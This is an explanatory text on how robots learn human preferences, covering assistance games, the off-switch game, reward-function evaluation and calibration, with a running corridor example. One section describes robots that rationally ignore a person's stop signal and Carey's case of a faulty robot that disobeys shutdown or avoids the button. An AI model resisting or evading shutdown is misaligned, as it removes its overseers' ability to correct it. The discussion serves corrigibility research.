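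Losey and O'Malley (2018) developed a compromise between average and worst-case planning in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*. In their example, a robot arm carries coffee near a laptop and a table. Someone pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it further from the table. If the robot keeps only its best estimate of what the person wants, it will avoid both from then on, although the person may have wanted it to cross the table.

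Their method tracks the uncertainty of each estimate with a *Kalman filter*, so the robot can be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. The earlier calculation for Ana's drifting limit was a simple case of this filter. While the person is still correcting it, the robot chooses starting positions or surroundings where a correction would reduce its uncertainty most. Once the corrections stop, it plans for the worst case in a small set of preferences, which contains its estimate and others one standard deviation away. For Ana, the mean is 2.3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.3, so this robot would go wide for detours of up to 3.6 seconds, while a robot that used the average would do so only up to 2.3.

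In simulations without human participants, the robots that tracked uncertainty learned faster than one that kept only a best estimate, even though the simulated person's corrections were biased in a way that broke the filter's assumptions. Choosing the surroundings helped most when the robot had already learned one preference well but not the other. Losey and O'Malley illustrated the cautious planning with example paths but didn't measure whether it left the person better off.

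### Choosing which question to ask

When a robot can ask many questions, a common approach is to pick the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a method of this kind, in which the robot shows someone two behaviours and asks which they prefer. It chooses the pair with the highest *information gain*, which for Ana's limit is

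information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | c) ]

H measures how unpredictable the answer is, from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when it is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. The second term is the unpredictability that would remain if the robot already knew c.

Without the second term, the robot could ask pointless questions. Suppose it asks Ana to choose between two identical close passes. She would pick at random whatever her limit was, so her answer scores a full bit for unpredictability but the information gain is zero. If the robot instead asks her to choose between a close pass and a 2-second wait, with a β of 1, her answer scores 0.99 bits. Her inconsistency accounts for 0.78 of these, which leaves a gain of 0.21. A robot that looked only for unpredictable answers would prefer the first question. Bıyık reports that choosing questions by information gain made learning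 ten times as data-efficient as the methods in use at the time.

People may still find the questions arbitrary, because the most informative comparison can involve two behaviours that nobody would want, or be unrelated to the previous question. Losey and O'Malley's robot seeks out what it is unsure about, so someone who sees it head for the table again may conclude that it ignored their last correction. A question can also mislead the robot. If Ana has no preference between two options but has to pick one, her answer will look like evidence of a preference.

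An informative answer may not help the robot decide. If the next detour takes 4 seconds, asking Ana whether her limit is above 2 seconds would provide 0.99 bits if she answered perfectly, but the robot would pass closely whatever she said. Asking whether it is above 4 seconds would provide only 0.47 bits, but it would save her an average of 0.1 seconds per pass because the robot would go wide if she said yes.

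Bıyık describes several later methods that deal with these problems:

- People can answer "about the same", or say how strongly they prefer one option.
- The robot can ask whether someone wants more or less of something, such as speed, which helps to show why they preferred an option.
- Each scenario can follow from the person's previous choice.
- The robot can choose questions to serve other aims than reducing its uncertainty about the weights.
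- People can comment in ordinary language on a single behaviour. This was almost twice as fast for them as comparing pairs, and their choice of what to comment on is itself informative.

The robot also needs a rule for when not to ask. Bıyık's group derived one from information gain, so that the robot eventually stops asking. A simple confidence threshold can work badly if it measures confidence in the person's limit rather than in the best action. Suppose the robot asks whenever no single limit has a probability of at least 90%. It would then question Ana when the detour would take 8 seconds, even though passing close is best under all three limits. It would do better to ask only when it is unsure which action is best and a mistake would be worse than the interruption.

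A robot that does nothing when it is unsure is safer than one that guesses, but it may not help much. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant like this in a version of the building game Minecraft, where it helped a player build a house without seeing the plan. The assistant predicted the player's next actions and built only when it was highly confident. With a simulated player, it contributed about 2% of the house and reduced the player's actions only from 245 to 240.

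### Assistance games

So far, Ana has walked as she normally would and answered the robot's questions. If she knows the robot is trying to help her, she may also change her behaviour to make her preferences clearer. Assistance games, the formal version of Russell's proposal, allow for this because the person and the robot both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

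A robot can share a person's reward without adopting the person's wishes as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot watching someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

The paper's main example shows why a person can benefit from teaching the robot. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

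Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Ordinary IRL assumes that the person never gives up reward like this, so it produces wrong estimates of what people prefer when they are trying to teach.

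Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. An expert who only sought reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teacher who took the robot's learning into account visited the other good area too. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned best when it assumed the person was moderately reliable. When it assumed the person was perfect, many reward functions led to the same path, so the teacher could not show which one was right.

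Waiting is sometimes the most helpful action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a cooking example in which a person waits if picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot about the recipe. Ana could similarly slow down early and leave a wide gap, even when she could easily walk on.

### Letting Ana stop the robot

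Stopping a robot is another way to tell it something. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person decide whether to stop it. Let U be how much better the plan is for the person than stopping, and let π(U) be the probability that the person lets it go ahead. Announcing the plan is the best choice when

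E[ π(U) × U ] > max( E[U], 0 )

The left side is the average outcome if the person decides, and the right side is the better of the average outcomes from acting at once and switching off. A person who never makes mistakes allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the left side is never smaller than the right. It is larger whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

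In the corridor, suppose the robot signals that it is about to pass Ana closely, and she can raise a hand to make it pull over, which delays her by 2 seconds. U is then 2 − c, which is 1, −1 or −3 for the three limits and averages −0.3. If the robot decides alone, it pulls over and scores zero. If it lets Ana decide and she is always right, it averages 0.45. This equals the value of a perfect answer, because whether she raises her hand shows the robot which action is better. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, the average falls to 0.19, which is still better than deciding alone.

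The result depends on the robot being uncertain about its objective and the person being reasonably reliable. A robot that is certain of its objective learns nothing when someone stops it, so it has no reason to allow this unless the person is always right. But a robot with no idea what people want will propose poor plans, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

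### Solving larger games

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn later. Earlier studies mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer, but in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing in this game because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues' system, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these estimates to plan. With the simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179.

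It also helped real players, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. The system could also learn from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

These results depended on a good model of the player. A model that chose actions roughly by the Boltzmann rule predicted real people's actions poorly, and it finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while they finished 42%. The best assistants trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of recordings from five people.

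Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for games that repeat many times. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions each for the person and the robot, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. The algorithms don't check every pair, but over time they earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

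The guarantee allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the robot does, so it doesn't cover a robot that gets Ana used to close passes. The robot also has to see the reward after every round, so in the corridor Ana would have to tell it how good each pass was for her.

A third advance applies to games that a robot can solve in a single step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified games in which every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. In these games, one action can reveal to the robot exactly what a sufficiently reliable person wants. Their method also answers one of the objections below.

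### When the robot does better by ignoring her

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that it shrinks as the robot learns. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot, Rob, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it gives a 90% chance that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking Alice and doing what she says is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But if her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because Rob mishears her or she isn't honest with herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

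This is consistent with Good's theorem, because learning from someone is different from deferring to them. If Alice's answers mislead Rob 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose that after months of watching, the robot thinks there is a 98% chance that Ana's limit is 1 and a 2% chance that it is 3. If the detour takes 2 seconds, passing closely at once is worth 0.96 on average, and letting Ana decide is worth 0.98 if she never makes a mistake. If she gives the wrong signal more than 2% of the time, the robot scores higher by ignoring her raised hand.

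One reply is that a robot shouldn't always obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that an automated car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off on the road. If the robot's confidence is justified, ignoring a mistaken signal is better for the person. Neth accepts this only for a robot whose prior is reasonable. The proposal was attractive because designers can't write down people's preferences correctly, and Neth argues that writing down the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

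*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can lead a robot to ignore a shutdown command. In one game, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 points to the person. One robot in ten has an error that reverses a sign, so it rates the harmful action even higher than the good one. When the person tells it to shut down, this robot has no reason to obey, because every preference it considers possible favours carrying on. A faulty robot faces the harmful action in 5% of games. Averaged over all games, the person loses 2.5 points per game this way, which is more than they can gain from the robots that work properly.

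A wrong prior can have the same effect even when the person is perfectly reliable. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a tower. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of 20%. The person puts a block at the side. Someone working alone would always do this for the first shape and half the time for the second, so the robot's probability for the first shape rises only to 33%. The robot then puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. Starting on top would have made the first shape impossible. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one-third, a person who wants that shape can't correct the robot in time.

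Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear, without any drawback, by putting a block on top. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign of the first shape, and becomes certain of it however improbable it seemed before. Earlier research had criticised such methods because they work less well when the person isn't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control. But they tested the method only on the block game, without human participants. People in a corridor often drift sideways for no particular reason, so the robot could become certain of something Ana never meant to signal.

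A robot may also have reason not to defer when it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if it asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer, and runs the older code at once, since that can do little harm. The paper also describes cases in which giving the person more information made the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should, but only under conditions that include the robot knowing what the person has observed.

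Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module that designers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the robot is faulty. In the game with the reversed sign, a robot that always obeys a shutdown command gives the person an average gain of 0.9 points. However, a faulty robot may still avoid situations in which someone could stop it. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. Depending on the size of the reward, the robot either shut down when it was working properly or still avoided the button if doing so brought even a slight benefit.

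For a corridor robot, a raised hand or a button could cut the power to the wheels regardless of the robot's estimate of c. If the robot has the 98% confidence above and Ana signals wrongly 5% of the time, she would lose an average of 0.03 seconds per pass if the robot always obeyed her and its estimate was right. If the estimate is wrong, she can still stop the robot.

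## Checking what the robot has learned

An off switch limits the harm from a wrong estimate, but designers would rather find the error before Ana has to stop the robot. They can check whether the robot predicts her next action, measure how far its reward function is from hers and how much worse off its choices leave her in new situations, and ask her what she thinks of it. A robot can pass some of these tests and fail others.

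### Right in the corridor, wrong in the lift

Suppose every close pass in the corridor lasts one second, and the robot has learned that Ana loses 3 points per close pass. In fact, she loses 3 points for every second that someone is close to her. Both rules subtract the same number of points in the corridor, so the robot predicts her choices there as well as if it knew her true reward function.

Ana gets into a lift with the robot for a 20-second ride. The robot can stay, or it can get out, which delays her by 10 seconds. According to its reward function, Ana will lose 3 points if it stays and 10 if it gets out, so it stays. She actually loses 60 points, 50 more than if it had got out.

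Prediction is the easiest test to run with a real person because it needs only her choices. But as Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) point out in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, the result depends on which choices the designers test. For example, corridor recordings would not reveal the mistake about the lift, however many there were. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), the log-likelihood, a common score for predictions, is also hard to interpret on its own and is better suited to comparing methods.

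In a simulation, designers know the true reward function and can measure how far the learned one is from it. One common measure is *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the two functions' lists of weights, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give an example in which a user cares equally about short paths and smooth turns. Estimated weights of 0.4 and 0.6 have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's, and so do weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but each estimate produced the better path on one of two routes. They also proved that there is no limit on how much reward the user may lose, even when alignment is just short of 1.

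Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a measure called EPIC. It first removes differences that come only from potential shaping, which doesn't affect the best behaviour. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a sample of situations and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. If the sample contains only a 2-second wait, a 4-second wait and a one-second close pass, the distance is 0, because Ana's reward function and the robot's both give −2, −4 and −3. If the sample also includes the two options in the lift, the distance rises to about 0.75. Ana's function gives −60 for staying and the robot's gives −3, while both give −10 for getting out. This calculation omits the correction for shaping to keep the arithmetic simple.

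Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance guarantees low regret even in new environments, provided the sample covers the situations that arise there. A sample can also be too broad. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC may have to score impossible events, such as Ana jumping from the corridor into a moving lift. More seriously, nobody can supply Ana's true reward function for comparison. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that people use reward learning precisely when they can't write the reward function down.

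### Testing choices in new situations

Regret measures what matters most to Ana, but only in the situations that designers test. Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared random pairs of true and estimated weights on three robot tasks, measuring how much of the best possible reward the robot earned in two versions of each task. The average correlation between the results in the two versions was 0.44 for a mobile robot, 0.48 for a driving simulation and 0.80 for a robot that serves drinks. Because the estimated weights were random rather than learned, these figures show how much the choice of test can matter, but not how well any particular learning method transfers.

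Gleave and colleagues tested learned reward functions in a maze where an agent had to get around a wall. They trained new policies on each reward function in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from the truth | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
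| The true one | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations by one IRL method | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Deliberately misleading | 0.02 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The IRL method trained a policy and a reward function together. That policy did well, but new policies trained on the finished reward function did badly even in the same maze. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied such failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* and recommended that researchers routinely test learned reward functions by training new policies from scratch.

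The misleading function was correct except near one spot, where it gave a larger reward than at the goal. Its distance from the truth looked small because the sample came from random movements that rarely reached that spot. When the sample also included an expert's movements, which got past the wall more often, the distance rose to 0.40.

A low average error can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose one in every 1,000 recorded situations is a shared lift ride, and the robot's reward function is right about everything else. Its average error is only 0.057 points, yet it chooses wrongly on every such ride. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a robot can reach that level and still choose badly,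 mainly because a robot acting on its reward function meets a different mix of situations from the one in the data.

### Asking Ana for a verdict

Ana could tell the designers that the robot stood too close in the lift, even if none of them had thought to measure it. They could also ask her to rank several behaviours and check whether the robot's reward function ranks them in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this kind. The robot's function scores a shared lift ride the same as a close pass in the corridor, but Ana would rank the lift ride last. The designers could find this mistake from her ranking without knowing her weights, as long as the lift ride was among the behaviours they asked her to rank.

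Ana's verdict is a weaker test if the robot learned from her approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that when human approval is used both to train and to test a system, the training and the test tend to fail in the same cases. If Ana approved of a manoeuvre during training because she didn't notice how long it delayed the people behind her, she will probably approve of it in the test too.

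### Calibration

A robot's forecasts are *calibrated* if events that it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Suppose that before each of 100 meetings, the robot gives an 80% chance of a wide pass, and Ana goes wide in 60. The standard error, the typical difference that chance would produce if the forecasts were right, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The gap of 20 percentage points is five standard errors. If the model were right, 60 or fewer wide passes would occur less than once in 100,000 such tests, so the model is wrong. With only 10 meetings, the standard error would be 13 percentage points, and six wide passes would be only weak evidence against the model.

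This calculation treats the meetings as independent. If they took place on 25 mornings, and Ana behaved the same way throughout each morning, the standard error would be 0.08 and the gap 2.5 standard errors. The robot should also update its forecast before every meeting. Otherwise it can fail the test merely because it started out unsure. Suppose it forecasts 80% because it considers two limits equally likely, a higher one that implies Ana will go wide 95% of the time and a lower one that implies 65%. If the lower limit is correct, she will go wide in about 65 of 100 meetings, and a robot that keeps forecasting 80% can fail even though its model included the correct limit.

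A robot can be well calibrated while knowing little about Ana. If she goes wide in 60% of all her meetings, a robot that always forecasts 60% is calibrated even if it ignores the length of the detour. Designers should therefore check calibration separately within groups of meetings, such as short and long detours, or mornings and evenings. Even if the model is right, about one group in 20 will be more than two standard errors off by chance.

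### When the real cause isn't on the list

Suppose Ana doesn't much mind closeness but hates being approached from behind. She would accept a 1-second delay to avoid a close pass from the front and a 6-second delay to avoid one from behind. With a β of 1 and a 2-second detour, she goes wide in 27% of meetings from the front and 98% of those from behind. If both kinds are equally common, she goes wide in 63% of all meetings.

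A robot that tracks only distance and delay will attribute this to a general dislike of closeness, which Ana will accept a delay of up to about 2.5 seconds to avoid. Its forecast of 63% is perfectly calibrated for a 2-second detour. But when the robot is coming toward Ana, it makes her wait 2 seconds, though she would accept only 1. When a wide pass takes 4 seconds, the robot passes her closely from behind instead, which is 2 points worse for her than waiting.

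Splitting the meetings by direction would expose the problem, but the robot doesn't record direction. Designers may have to watch video of the meetings that the robot predicted worst, or ask Ana about them.

They can also start with a longer list of features. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested this with simulated users of assistive robots. Leaving out a feature that users cared about sharply increased errors in predicting their preferences, while adding irrelevant features did only modest harm. Park and Collins recommend keeping any feature that plausibly matters but not adding measurements indiscriminately.

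### Learning less from unexplained input

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a way for a robot arm to check whether any of its hypotheses explains a person's push. In the paper's example, a woman pushes an arm away from her body, which also brings it closer to the table. An ordinary learner would lower the arm, because it has a feature for height but none for distance from people.

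The method compares her push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then estimates how efficient she was:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which she can push. Suppose she can push in two directions, down and sideways, and only pushing down changes a feature in the robot's model. If she pushes 1 unit down and 3 sideways, she has used far more effort than lowering the arm required, and β̂ is 0.11. If she pushes 1 unit down and half a unit sideways, β̂ is 4, which suggests that she meant to lower the arm.

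The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push was relevant to something it knows, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The higher this probability, the more the robot learns from the push, from hardly anything if the push is probably irrelevant to the normal amount if it is certainly relevant.

Bobu and colleagues first recorded 12 people pushing a robot arm to correct its height, its distance from them or the angle of a cup. They then ran the calculation on these recordings with different features hidden from the robot. β̂ was significantly higher when people were correcting a feature the robot knew about than when they were correcting a hidden one. Pushes meant to correct a hidden feature still changed the known features enough to mislead an ordinary learner.

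Another 12-person study tested the method while the robot was learning. Participants corrected something that the robot either had or lacked a feature for. When the robot lacked the feature, the cautious robot's regret was significantly lower than an ordinary learner's (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants reported less unintended learning by the cautious robot but didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

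One would expect this from a method that avoids wrong lessons without supplying the right one. In their 2020 follow-up, Bobu and colleagues likewise stress that the robot doesn't "magically learn the correct behavior". The method might also fail to notice Ana's dislike of being approached from behind. Stepping aside is an efficient way to gain distance, so her behaviour would look relevant to distance, a feature the robot already has.

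### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations provide little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) addresses this problem. In its example, someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances, either because the person doesn't care about the laptop or because they couldn't attend to everything at once.

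Their method works as follows:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with what simulated demonstrators produce when they do and don't attend to that feature.
3. It finds the set of features that the person most probably neglected. A language model has already removed features that it judges irrelevant to the task.
4. The robot names the neglected features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.
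5. It learns from both sets, assuming a high β for the named features in the new demonstrations and a low β for them in the old ones. For the other features, it does the reverse.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and then received up to five more. When one feature was neglected, asking about the features the method identified worked better than asking about random ones. It also worked better when two were neglected, but how much better depended on which two. The method did at least as well as random questions when the researchers added four irrelevant objects and used a language model to filter them out.

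The team then tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before each set of three demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the motion it had learned, or named the neglected feature. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the motions the robot would choose, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available motions.

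| What the robot did first | Average change in quality |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed what it had learned | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, but only by about 2% of the range. Most of that improvement depended on the separate values of β in step 5. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the result after an explanation was −0.017. When they used the separate values of β in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. An explanation does justify using those values, because the robot has asked people to attend to a particular feature. Participants who only saw the robot's motion often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

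Explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the motion, and two preferred no guidance.

The experimenters told participants in advance that all four features mattered, and the explanation always named the right one. The study therefore didn't test whether the robot can find the neglected feature from real people's demonstrations, or whether it can distinguish a feature someone neglected from one they don't care about. The method also works only if the feature is on its list. The language model keeps features that a typical person would consider necessary, so it might remove one that matters only to Ana.

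### When adapting to a person builds trust

Repairing a reward function takes effort, so it matters whether people benefit from a robot that knows their individual preferences. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. Students searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a computer agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the robot took about 15 seconds, but participants who entered without it lost 5 points of health if a gunman was inside. The right choice depended on how a participant weighed health against time.

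Each participant worked with three versions of the agent. The first assumed that the participant shared its weights. The second learned the participant's weights and used them to predict their behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third adopted the weights it learned. In one experiment, with 30 students, learning started from a good prior based on earlier participants in the same task. In another, with 24 other students, it started with all weights equally likely.

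| Measure | Doesn't learn | Learns but keeps its own weights | Adopts the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, good prior | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no useful prior | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, good prior | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Recommendations followed, no useful prior | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance, good prior | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
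| Team performance, no useful prior | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Without a useful prior, adopting the person's weights significantly increased trust and the number of recommendations people followed, and it reduced their workload. With a good prior, it had none of these effects, probably because there was little left to correct. Participants even said they would rely less on the adapting agent than on the one that didn't learn, perhaps because small adjustments made it less predictable. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, because people had enough information to decide for themselves.

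The benefit may also depend on how dangerous the task is. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated the same task with different levels of danger. Mismatched weights greatly reduced trust when threats were common but made little difference when they were rare. This is partly because the simulated people were designed to gain trust whenever the recommended action turned out better for them than the alternative. The paper's human results are the same as those of the 24-person experiment, in which 23 of the 40 sites contained a threat, so the claim about low-risk tasks still needs to be tested with people.

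### How much precision is worth having

The same reasoning applies in the corridor. Suppose limits in the building have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1, and the robot treats everyone as if their limit were 3. When the detour takes 2 seconds, it always goes wide, which is wrong for the 16% of people whose limit is below 2. Knowing everyone's limit exactly would save an average of only 0.08 seconds per pass. But if the robot's prior came from another building and limits here average 1 second, the same knowledge would save 1.08 seconds per pass.

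The value of precision also depends on how long the detours are. Exact knowledge would save 0.4 seconds per pass at a 3-second detour, where the good prior helps least, but almost nothing at an 8-second detour.

Most of the comparisons needed to learn a person's preferences can go toward distinguishing options that the person finds almost equally good, where a mistake hardly matters. Park and Collins counted how many comparisons their method needed to predict simulated users' choices with 10% error. On a test that included many near ties, it needed about 413, which would take a person nearly 14 hours at two minutes each. When the test contained only clearer differences, about 50 were enough.

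### A checklist for finding the fault

Designers should start with the recordings, because a tracking error can look like almost any other problem. They can then work down the list.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot becomes certain after a few meetings | It counts one event several times, or β is too high | Merge related clips and measure β where the person's preference is obvious |
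| Forecasts were good but have become worse | The person's preference or the building has changed | Give recent meetings more weight and check whether the robot caused the change |
| Forecasts are right on average but wrong in some places | A feature is missing, or β varies | Watch those meetings, ask about them and test the new feature on fresh recordings |
| Corrections are an inefficient way to change any known feature | A feature is missing | Learn less from those corrections and ask what they were for |
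| A feature varies widely across demonstrations | The person is indifferent or wasn't attending to it | Ask whether it matters, then request demonstrations that focus on it |
| Forecasts are good, but equally good reward functions recommend different actions in a new place | The old recordings don't settle the question | Observe or ask the person there, and follow a cautious norm until then |
| A new policy trained on the same reward function behaves badly | The reward function is right only in familiar situations | Add evidence from a wider range of situations and retrain |
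| Everything fits, but the person objects | They want the robot to behave differently from them, or the test left something out | Ask about the robot's own behaviour and add their objection to the tests |

### What simulated people cannot show

Simulated people are useful because designers know their true reward functions and can calculate distance and regret exactly. Designers can also change one thing at a time, such as the amount of noise. Park and Collins acknowledge that with real people it is hard to tell an error in the method from noise, a missing feature or a person who is still adapting to the robot.

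A simulated person has a stable limit only because a programmer gave them one, so simulations can't show whether real people have one, or whether the programmer included everything that people care about. Simulated people also often choose by the same rule that the robot assumes, so testing with them can't show whether that rule is right. Park and Collins varied the mathematical form of their simulated users' preferences and still got errors of only 6 to 8% after 1,000 comparisons. But each user had a fixed reward function, and a real person would need more than 33 hours to answer that many questions.

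Simulated people may also make mistakes in unrealistic ways. Those in Merker and colleagues' experiments ignored some features completely, while real people may only pay less attention to them. PRISM's pedestrians gave way according to a single trait that the programmers had defined. The pizza-making robot did much worse with real partners than with simulated ones.

A simulation also can't show whether Ana feels better about a robot that has learned her limit. To find out, designers could give her a week with that robot and a week with one that uses the building's average, without telling her which is which. In a similar comparison, Bhat and colleagues had every participant work with all three versions of the agent.
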